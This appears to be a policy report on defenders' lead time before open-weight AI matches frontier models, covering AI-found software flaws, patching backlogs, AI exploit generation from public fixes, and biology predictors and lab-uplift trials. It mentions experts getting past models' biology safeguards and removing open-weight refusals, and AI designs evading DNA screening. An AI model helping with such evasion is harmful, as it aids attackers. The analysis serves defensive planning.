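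People still have to check the results. In an early OpenAI run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's security researchers now review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the maintainers.

Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings from its own search of open-source software are real. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, the data transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 reports published about it. Both figures could be right, because curl has been checked so much that few real flaws are left, and false alarms therefore make up a larger share of what a search finds. For a heavily checked program, confirming the findings may take more time than the search saves.

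### Repairing Firefox

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser is the best-documented example of fast repair. In early 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a flaw that Claude had found. Mozilla asked for more, and the search produced over 100 bug reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes Mozilla treating the bug reports like a security incident and moving several engineering teams onto them. The fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February, a few weeks after Anthropic first contacted Mozilla.

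Mozilla then built its own bug-search system, first with publicly available models and later with Claude Mythos Preview. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420, about the same as for April alone. More than 100 people contributed code.

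Of the 423 bugs, Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques. AI models therefore found roughly 345 of the bugs, or four in five, even if none of the outsiders used AI.

The number of bugs is a poor measure of how much danger Mozilla removed. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity based on how they crashed the browser, and saved time for repairs by not checking whether an attacker could exploit them. A single high-severity bug is also usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of protection and an attacker needs a flaw in each.

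Few projects could match this pace. Mozilla was searching its own code, so it did not have to report the flaws to anyone else, and it already had systems for sorting bugs and shipping fixes. Many open-source projects have a small team and little or no security staff.

A large repair effort also leaves some flaws unrepaired. Mozilla said in the spring that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 high-severity flaws in the browser, and according to PCQuest, Mozilla had already released fixes for many of them. Some of the 81 may be in code written since April, but stronger models seem to find flaws that weaker ones miss. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* reports that in June OpenAI had built only about two dozen Linux exploits of the same type with an earlier model.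 OpenAI may have spent much less on that search.

### The backlog in Linux and open-source software

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that wrote a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws. But maintainers have to review a patch before they accept it. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day scan and manual analysis, the maintainers had added fixes for 61 of the flaws to the main version of the kernel, and 43 more fixes were in staging. Another 299 flaws had reached public reporting and discussion.

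At 61 fixes every ten days, the maintainers would need about five months to fix all 948. The pace could be faster, because OpenAI was still sending its reports, starting with the most serious flaws, as the Linux developers had suggested. It could also be slower, because the same maintainers receive reports from many other people. Google counted 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities across all software in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January.

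The volume caused trouble well before October. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that AI reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, people were using the same tools to find the same flaws, often on the same day, and maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that the flaw was already fixed. By 8 November he was more hopeful. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him as writing that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

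The duplicate reports also support the warning in *The Oracle's Gambit* that secrecy protects users for less time when many people can find the same flaw.

Project Glasswing, which began in April with about 50 partners, has produced the largest numbers. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress had been limited by how fast people could find flaws, but now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them.

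CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic had found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that defenders had released just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the vulnerabilities found. Even if every patch had fixed a different critical or high-severity vulnerability, 72% of those would have remained unpatched.

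The data came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. The 7% is a rough figure because it is unclear how carefully those organisations counted their patches. Many of the less severe flaws may never need an urgent fix.

The record for open-source software is worse. Anthropic keeps a public ledger that appears to cover only flaws it found itself in open-source projects. According to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, by June the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97. VulnCheck, a security company, has followed the ledger since then and counted 202 fixes in total by September and 217 by November. From September to November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, for a total of 37,966, while the number of fixes rose by only 15.

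The 217 figure undercounts Glasswing's repairs. Mozilla alone fixed more Mythos Preview bugs than that in Firefox 150, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But the contrast between Mozilla and the projects in the ledger is what one would expect if the main shortage is of people who can review and fix code. In September, five months after the project began, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and VulnCheck noted that Anthropic pointed to the human work of validating and coordinating reports.

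To help with this work, OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders access to its hacking models. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) presented new tools meant to speed up patching as well as discovery. Under a related initiative, Patch the Planet, security engineers work directly with maintainers to check suspected flaws and improve how projects test and release software. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* lists curl and the programming languages Go and Python among the participants. If Torvalds is right that Linux fixes now outpace reports, this kind of help may be part of the reason, although nobody has tested that.

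### Telling the right people first

A flaw in widely used software needs more than a fix from its maintainers. Companies that distribute the software may have to adapt the fix to older versions, and hosting companies may have to protect thousands of websites. OpenAI and its partners spent two months responding to flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. The experience led OpenAI to propose a process in five stages, which Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) sets out:

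1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors, hosting companies and security vendors, get early notice.
3. Responders bring in government agencies.
4. Maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After the fix ships, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

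OpenAI suggests three tests for early notice: whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs to respond, and whether maintainers can trust it with confidential details. Maintainers make the final decision. Telling more organisations gives more of them time to prepare but makes a leak more likely. OpenAI is still asking others how to balance these effects and how long the details should stay secret.

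The PHP case is a reason to keep that period short. One company found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the security firm Wiz found both independently. The two-month response fits easily into a seven-month lead, but it uses up half of a four-month lead before most operators can begin installing anything. OpenAI's process lets responders change the timeline if a flaw leaks, attackers start using it or a public patch reveals it.

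### Why a fix starts the attackers' clock

During the patch gap, attackers compare the software before and after the fix to work out what the developers repaired, then attack people who have not yet updated. For open-source software, attackers can start before the release, because developers often add the fix to the public code days or weeks before users can install it.

Turning a fix into an exploit used to take experts weeks, which protected users who updated late. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In 2023, exploits for the Citrix Bleed flaw became public after about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. These figures come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers tested how much faster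 AI models could turn fixes into exploits.

Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. The model built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the release with that fix. The median wait between a fix appearing in the public code and its release was 19 days. They chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them.

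The test used the engine on its own, so the exploits did not have to get past the browser's other protections. Eight of 18 therefore overstates how many of these fixes would have exposed Firefox users to a complete attack. Even so, the models' results differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public with safeguards, built two exploits when the researchers switched those safeguards off.

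Mythos Preview could also build exploits from fixes to software whose source code is private. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with 21 fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows, using only material that anyone can get on the day of an update. Mythos Preview again built eight complete exploits, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 built none. All eight exploits require an existing account on the computer, as the Linux exploits do.

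Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in its lowest-risk group. Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers could do, so a company that uses these ratings to decide which updates to delay may now delay them too long.

When Anthropic published these results on 8 June, attackers had no open-weight model of similar ability. GLM-5.3's weights became public less than three months later. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's October test of what an unsophisticated attacker could do with that model. The test used the complete Firefox browser and only information available when each version came out.

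GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and the time limit was 48 hours.

The result is less alarming than the price suggests. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. That fix should make the next attack harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues caution that a better setup or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

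The experiment still matters for the timing of repairs, because fixes published early in the lead are safer than the same fixes published at the end. A published fix gives attackers a clue that takes an expert weeks to use, but only a day or two once attackers have an adequate substitute for the frontier model. Mozilla published its hundreds of fixes in April, before attackers had an open-weight substitute. A project that publishes a similar batch today gives its users only days to update.

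Faster releases help but are not enough on their own. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes visible at a random time and goes out in the next weekly release, it is visible for more than 48 hours before release in 71% of cases and for more than 12 hours in 93%. An attacker working at GLM-5.3's speed would often have an exploit ready before the update shipped.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and not publishing several together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Mozilla is already moving in this direction. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that the company said on 29 October that it would schedule some fixes by layer of defence, so that an attacker who learns of a flaw in one layer has fewer clues about a flaw in the next. It also keeps some of the tests that accompany a fix confidential until users have the update,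 because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

### Installing the fix

The stage from release to installation varies the most in length. With Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, an update typically reaches 90% of enrolled devices in seven days, and devices that have not restarted are forced to on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this is on the faster side of current practice. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that companies can take more than six months to patch client software on 90% of their machines.

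AI has done little to speed up installing updates, because administrators still have to test each one and find a time when they can switch systems off. Industrial control systems and medical devices are even harder to update because they often have fixed maintenance windows, software that only the manufacturer can change, or contracts that promise uninterrupted service.

Suppose a factory can install software fixes only during a yearly maintenance stop, and a fix comes out on a random date. The wait for the next stop averages six months and can be almost 12. If attackers catch up four months after the fix comes out, only a third of such factories will have installed it. If they catch up after seven months, 58% will have. Using AI to find flaws faster would not change these numbers.

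A company that can't patch in time can still limit the damage. OpenAI advises assuming that, if an attacker is well resourced, anyone with an ordinary account on an out-of-date computer has full control of it. It recommends isolating programs from each other so that an attacker who breaks into one does not get everything. Protection of this kind can also stop attacks that use flaws nobody has found yet. After several researchers used the same kind of trick to escape Firefox's protections, Mozilla changed the browser's design to block it. When Mythos Preview and other models searched Firefox for flaws, they tried this route many times and failed.

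Faster exploit development in the laboratory has not yet led to widespread attacks on the flaws that Anthropic disclosed. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to the company and found evidence of real attacks on only two. This is weak reassurance, because attackers try to avoid detection and one catalogue entry can cover many flaws. Mozilla, for example, grouped 316 bugs under three entries. Google also found that the number of vulnerabilities under attack each month rose during 2026, along with the number disclosed.

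### Who gets early access

Access has widened since April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, which quadrupled the partnership. In October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access. The lowest covers defensive work, and individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for it. The middle level adds authorised test attacks and is only for organisations. The highest, which existing Glasswing members will move into, is for organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic vets its applicants together with the US government.

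OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels, Blue and Red, in August. GPT-6 Cyber is available only to members of Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued for getting the company's models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers could use similar abilities at scale.

Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* gives an example of what broader access can achieve. Max Justicz, who co-founded a robotics company and pursues security as a hobby, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, he took two hours to find a flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers released a fix.

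The same story gives reason for caution, because a criminal with a stolen driving licence could easily supply a photo of it. Justicz also says OpenAI later made Daybreak Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, which hinders honest users too. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part, which is few compared with the number of organisations that need protection.

Policy researchers Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped coin the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report. It means shaping access to AI so that defenders' abilities exceed attackers' by as much as possible. The strategy involves keeping powerful models away from attackers and making sure that defenders can use them. Ee and Kraprayoon think that both companies have neglected the second part.

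Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about what they call trailing-edge organisations, such as hospitals, water utilities and port authorities. These hold sensitive data or run essential services but spend too little on security, and banks outbid them for skilled staff. Many used to escape attack because there were too few skilled hackers to go after everyone, but cheaper attacks remove that protection. Security companies have little reason to build products for a small market of very different customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to step in.

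They propose three kinds of work. The first is deciding whom to help first, either companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers, or services whose failure would do the most harm, such as energy and water. The two approaches can lead to different choices. A cloud provider can quickly pass on better protection to thousands of customers, but that doesn't protect a waterworks pump that isn't connected to its service.

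Next, someone has to turn models into tools that a hospital or utility can use safely. Ee and Kraprayoon cite UPGRADE, a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and fix flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building a simulated hospital network so engineers can test fixes without risking patients.

Finally, the organisations need people who can install the tools and keep them running. Training enough specialists could take years, so Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside the organisations temporarily. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid and water systems, which could pay for some of this. Ee and Kraprayoon assume that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, so a government that starts designing a programme when a dangerous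 model appears will probably still be hiring when attackers get a comparable open-weight model. The programme therefore needs to be in place beforehand.

Small open-source projects need a different kind of help, because almost all other software includes their code. The Atlantic Council argues that efforts to find and disclose flaws are likely to fail if they ignore whether a project can respond. The ledger figures support this. Access to a stronger model can help volunteer maintainers write fixes, but only if they have time to review them.

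### What fits into 4, 7 and 12 months

Leads of four, seven and twelve months are useful for planning. Four months is Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models in general, and AISI's estimate for short hacking tasks. Seven months is the upper end of Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking. Twelve months is a rough upper limit on the wait until a frontier-level model fits on a home computer, though the wait for difficult hacking may be longer.

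The table below assumes that work begins on the first day of the lead and that no attacker gets a substitute before the lead ends. Because real dates are uncertain, a job that only just fits has a much lower chance of finishing in time, under the race formula, than a "yes" suggests. When one job has to follow another, their durations add up. A coordinated response like the one for PHP, followed by slow installation in large companies, takes more than eight months.

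| Job | Time needed | Fits in 4 months | Fits in 7 months | Fits in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the exposed part of the Linux kernel and analyse the results | 10 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install an update on Windows machines managed by Autopatch | 11 days to a forced restart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship a finished Firefox fix | 19 days (median, early 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix about 400 browser bugs with a staff of over 100 | 1 month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
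| Coordinate the response to a critical flaw in shared software such as PHP | 2 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix all 948 Linux flaws at the pace of the first ten days | About 5 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Get a patch for client software onto 90% of a company's machines, at the slow end | More than 6 months | No | Barely, if the fix is ready on day one | Yes |
| Coordinate a response and then install it at that slow pace | More than 8 months | No | No | Yes |
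| Patch factories that stop once a year (invented example) | Up to 12 months | A third of them | 58% of them | Yes, if the fix is ready on day one |
| Fix most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's ledger | 217 of 37,966 fixed after 7 months | No | No | Not at this pace |
| Train enough security specialists for hospitals and utilities | Possibly years | No | No | No |
| Replace hardware that has a flaw in its design | Up to decades | No | No | No |

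## Biology and scientific prediction models

Some AI models predict the results of experiments. Structure-prediction models predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and other models estimate how a mutation will change what a protein does. Drug companies use such predictions to choose which molecules to test. Someone trying to make a toxin or a virus more dangerous could use them too, so defenders benefit from having them first.

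AISI warns against applying its hacking lag to other fields, so the lag in biology has to be measured separately. Researchers can do this in the same way, from release dates and test scores. But a lag in biology is a weaker guide to defenders' lead time, because an attacker also has to make something in a laboratory, and many of the defences take much longer than a software fix.

### The lag behind AlphaFold 3

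Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the structures of proteins together with the DNA, RNA and small molecules (including most drugs) that bind to them. The company published the method but at first let people use the model only through its website. The MIT Jameel Clinic, a research centre for AI and health, noted that scientists criticised Google DeepMind for not fully opening the model and for barring commercial use.

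Four months later the start-up Chai Discovery released the weights of a similar model. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, which tests whether a model puts a small molecule in the right place on a protein, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The one-point lead means little, but a tie is enough to date when a model with released weights matched AlphaFold 3 on this test. The preprint *Chai-1* (2024) offered the weights for non-commercial use only, which would restrict a vaccine company but not an attacker.

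Researchers at MIT followed in November 2024 with Boltz-1, which anyone may use commercially. Its lag was about six and a half months, but the evidence that it matched AlphaFold 3 was at first indirect. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1*, had not yet received the AlphaFold 3 weights they had requested, so they compared their model only with Chai-1. The two did about equally well, and since Chai-1 had matched AlphaFold 3, the MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* concluded that Boltz-1 had too. A later version of the paper, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2025), included AlphaFold 3 in the comparison and found it slightly ahead, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

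The open models did not match AlphaFold 3 on every task. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR* found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat both of them at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors, two parts of the immune system, attach to their targets. On another benchmark, FoldBench, AlphaFold 3 predicted an acceptable structure for 47.9% of antibody targets, well ahead of the other models, according to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*. The lag was therefore longer for antibodies, which defenders need to design treatments.

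Reviewers disagree about whether Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, closed this gap. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes it as notably better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, while *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts its overall accuracy slightly below AlphaFold 3's. The lower estimate fits better with a later claim by ByteDance. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in February 2026 and claimed it was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across varied benchmarks with the same training data cut-off, model size and computing budget. By that standard, the lag was 21 months.

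There was hardly any lag in predicting how proteins fit together. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) used a community competition to compare AlphaFold 3 with methods based on AlphaFold 2, whose weights were already public. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures, so anyone with enough computing power already had an adequate substitute.

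| What counts as a match with AlphaFold 3 | Open model | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein complexes | AlphaFold 2 with heavy sampling | None | Cannot handle small molecules, DNA or RNA |
| Placing small molecules (PoseBusters) | Chai-1 | 4 months | One benchmark, run by the developer |
| General accuracy | Boltz-1 | 6.5 months | First compared only with Chai-1 |
| Better results under equal conditions | Protenix-v1 | 21 months | ByteDance's own claim |

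These lags all concern one model, so they do not establish a trend. They also do not measure a head start for defenders, because Google DeepMind gave academic users around the world access at the same time. Any malicious academics would have had access while commercial vaccine developers were still waiting.

### Predictors with secret methods

A small university group could replicate AlphaFold 3 quickly because its developer had published a description of the model and training took little computing. Wohlwend and colleagues began by rebuilding the model from that description. They trained on a public database of protein structures, with the same cut-off date as AlphaFold 3, and estimate that AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing as their model.

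Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, disclosed much less about its next system. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine that it kept proprietary. Scientific American reported that the results impressed scientists, but that the 27-page technical report offered little insight into how to reproduce them. The company claims that IsoDDE doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on protein–drug structures that differ greatly from its training data, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap beyond AlphaFold*.

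It is hard to tell when an open model has caught up with IsoDDE, because outsiders cannot run IsoDDE on new tests. They can only compare their own models with the results Isomorphic Labs chose to publish. Aureka Research released OpenDDE, an open-source drug discovery engine, in 2026, but the similar name is not evidence of similar accuracy. If no open model has matched IsoDDE, the gap passed eight months in October 2026, twice the time Chai-1 needed to catch up on PoseBusters.

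Secrecy probably explains part of the difference, though two models are not enough to prove it. IsoDDE may also be harder to copy because it used more computing power or private data. For planning, it is safer to assume a lag of perhaps four to seven months when a developer publishes its method and the training data are public. When the developer keeps both private, the lag may be much longer, but there are too few cases to estimate it.

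### General models on biology tasks

General chatbots can explain methods, write laboratory instructions and suggest why an experiment failed, but they don't replace structure predictors. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that chatbots first beat biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in 2024. By 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. The models still had trouble designing a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes.

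AISI puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on two measures that are not biology tests. The four-month figure comes from the Intelligence Index, and the eight-month figure, which AISI treats as an upper bound, comes from METR's benchmark.

Direct comparisons in biology show a gap in ability between frontier and open-weight models but do not give a good estimate of the time lag. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that frontier models had overtaken human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. On one such test, the open-weight model QwQ-32B scored 21.6% and other open-weight models scored below 20%. These open-weight models were probably not the largest available, so the scores may exaggerate the gap.

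OpenAI compared models more directly before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and compared the result with open and closed models. The trained model was still behind OpenAI's o3, a closed model released less than four months earlier, and was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. If the tests reflect real ability, open-weight models were therefore at least three and a half months behind in biology at that point. OpenAI had an interest in finding that its release was safe, but it also made an unusual effort to find the worst case.

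CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 contains newer results for science in general. The model scored 74.5% on a test of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap to GPT-5.5 is about the size of the statistical error. CAISI did not test biology skill separately. In another test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. This second test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

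No published evaluation gives a 2026 lag for biology in months. CAISI's six-month lag for GLM-5.2's general ability is a reasonable first guess, but hacking lags ranged from almost nothing to seven months depending on the task, and biology lags may vary as much.

For attackers without their own model, the open-weight release matters more in biology than in hacking, because developers have worked harder to block biological misuse of closed models. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past one leading model's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later. They eventually succeeded with every system they tested, but removing an open-weight model's refusals was quick and cheap.

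### Laboratory work and the attackers' clock

A person who downloads a hacking model can start attacking the same day, but a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, how much a biology model helps depends on how its ability combines with the user's expertise, access to a laboratory and the controls on ordering DNA.

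*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual biology filters, while the other could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

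The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

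The interval is wide because almost all participants failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect, but not a smaller one that would still be dangerous.

Other results favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

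Tests on a computer show much larger effects than the trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AISI found that AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions. The trial may have shown a smaller effect partly because the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner could not recognise as wrong. Both groups in the trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

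The trial is also dated. It ended in August 2025, and its newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anyone with the hardware can now download GLM-5.2, which is probably stronger than the models the participants used, since it roughly matches GPT-5.2, released four months after the trial. People have also become better at using AI, so the trial cannot set an upper limit on what a novice can do in late 2026. AISI reports that novices in its own studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, but it has not published enough detail to compare those studies with this trial.

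Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of an outbreak caused by people would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. No trial has found an effect that large.

Laboratory work can add to an attacker's substitution time, but not always by its full length. Suppose, for illustration, that an adequate open-weight model arrives after six months and the laboratory work takes 12. An attacker who needs the model before starting is ready after 18 months. One who sets up the laboratory and practises while waiting might be ready after 12. That attacker would be no faster if the model arrived after three months, so delaying it from three months to six would give defenders no extra time.

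A state that already has laboratories and trained staff may be able to use a structure predictor within days of getting it, so the release-date lag or a theft could determine when it acquires the capability. Predictors such as AlphaFold 3 also help experts more than novices, because someone has to judge which predictions are worth testing. The barrier may also fall for actors without laboratories or trained staff. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that automated laboratories, in which AI systems plan and run experiments, could take over some of the physical work.

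### How long the defences take

The most ambitious timetable for vaccines is the 100 Days Mission, which Britain launched in 2021 during its presidency of the G7. It aims to have approved rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and vaccines ready for production at scale within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring a public health emergency of international concern. The 100 days do not include any spread before the declaration, or the months needed to make billions of doses and vaccinate people.

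Nobody has met the 100-day target. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days later, on 2 December. That was 307 days after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, about three times the target. The large trial alone lasted almost four months, from late July to mid-November. Developing a vaccine in 100 days would therefore require doing much of the testing before the outbreak, or regulators willing to accept less evidence at first.

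Screening DNA orders works earlier in an attack. Companies that make DNA compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check suspicious customers. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous sequences from the screening software. Before publishing, they told the software's makers and worked with them for about ten months to develop and distribute a fix, which still missed a few per cent of the most worrying sequences. Screening also depends on every supplier taking part, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists desktop machines that let users make DNA in their own laboratories among the near-term concerns.

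The table compares these times with leads of four, eight and 12 months.

| Job | Clock starts when | Time needed | Fits in 4 months | Fits in 8 months | Fits in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine ready for production, if the 100 Days Mission succeeds | The WHO declares an emergency | 3.3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large trial of a vaccine, as for COVID-19 | A candidate is ready | Almost 4 months | Barely | Yes | Yes |
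| Fix for a gap in DNA screening | Researchers find the gap | About 10 months | No | No | Yes |
| First authorised COVID-19 vaccine | The genome is public | 10.7 months | No | No | Yes |
| First billion COVID-19 vaccine doses given | The genome is public | More than 15 months | No | No | No |

Most of the vaccine timelines cannot start when defenders get a new model, because nobody can make a vaccine against a pathogen that does not yet exist or that nobody has identified. In software, by contrast, the flaw is already in the code and defenders can look for it. During their lead time, defenders can instead develop prototype vaccines for families of viruses, run the early safety trials, and improve screening and detection.

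Stockpiles take a long time to build but can be used quickly. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so in an outbreak it would need to distribute doses rather than develop a vaccine. A vaccine stockpile works only against the disease it was made for. Masks and other protective equipment work against many airborne diseases, so governments can buy them without knowing which one is coming.

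The time attackers need for laboratory work makes these slower defences more worthwhile. Suppose building a stockpile of masks takes ten months on average and attackers get an adequate model after six months on average, with both times exponentially distributed. If the attackers needed only the model, the stockpile would be ready first with probability 0.38. The probability would rise to 0.81 if they then needed exactly 12 months of laboratory work, or to 0.71 if they did that work while waiting for the model. The delay helps DNA screening much less, because screening has to be in place when the attackers order the DNA, which may be early in the laboratory work.

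### Asking the defensive questions first

A developer with a strong scientific predictor could use it for defense before giving anyone else access. The developer could predict which mutations would let a circulating virus escape today's vaccines, so that manufacturers can prepare an update. It could look for approved drugs that might work against a new virus, which would save time because doctors already know how safe those drugs are. It could also search for sequences that screening software misses, as the Microsoft researchers did.

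The predictions still need testing in a laboratory. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes experiments that altered the part of a protein where a drug attaches. AlphaFold 3 still tended to place the drug as though it had memorised the original structure. A model with this weakness could easily be wrong about the effects of a mutation, which is what a vaccine maker most needs to know. Early access therefore helps defenders only if they also have laboratories ready to test the predictions.

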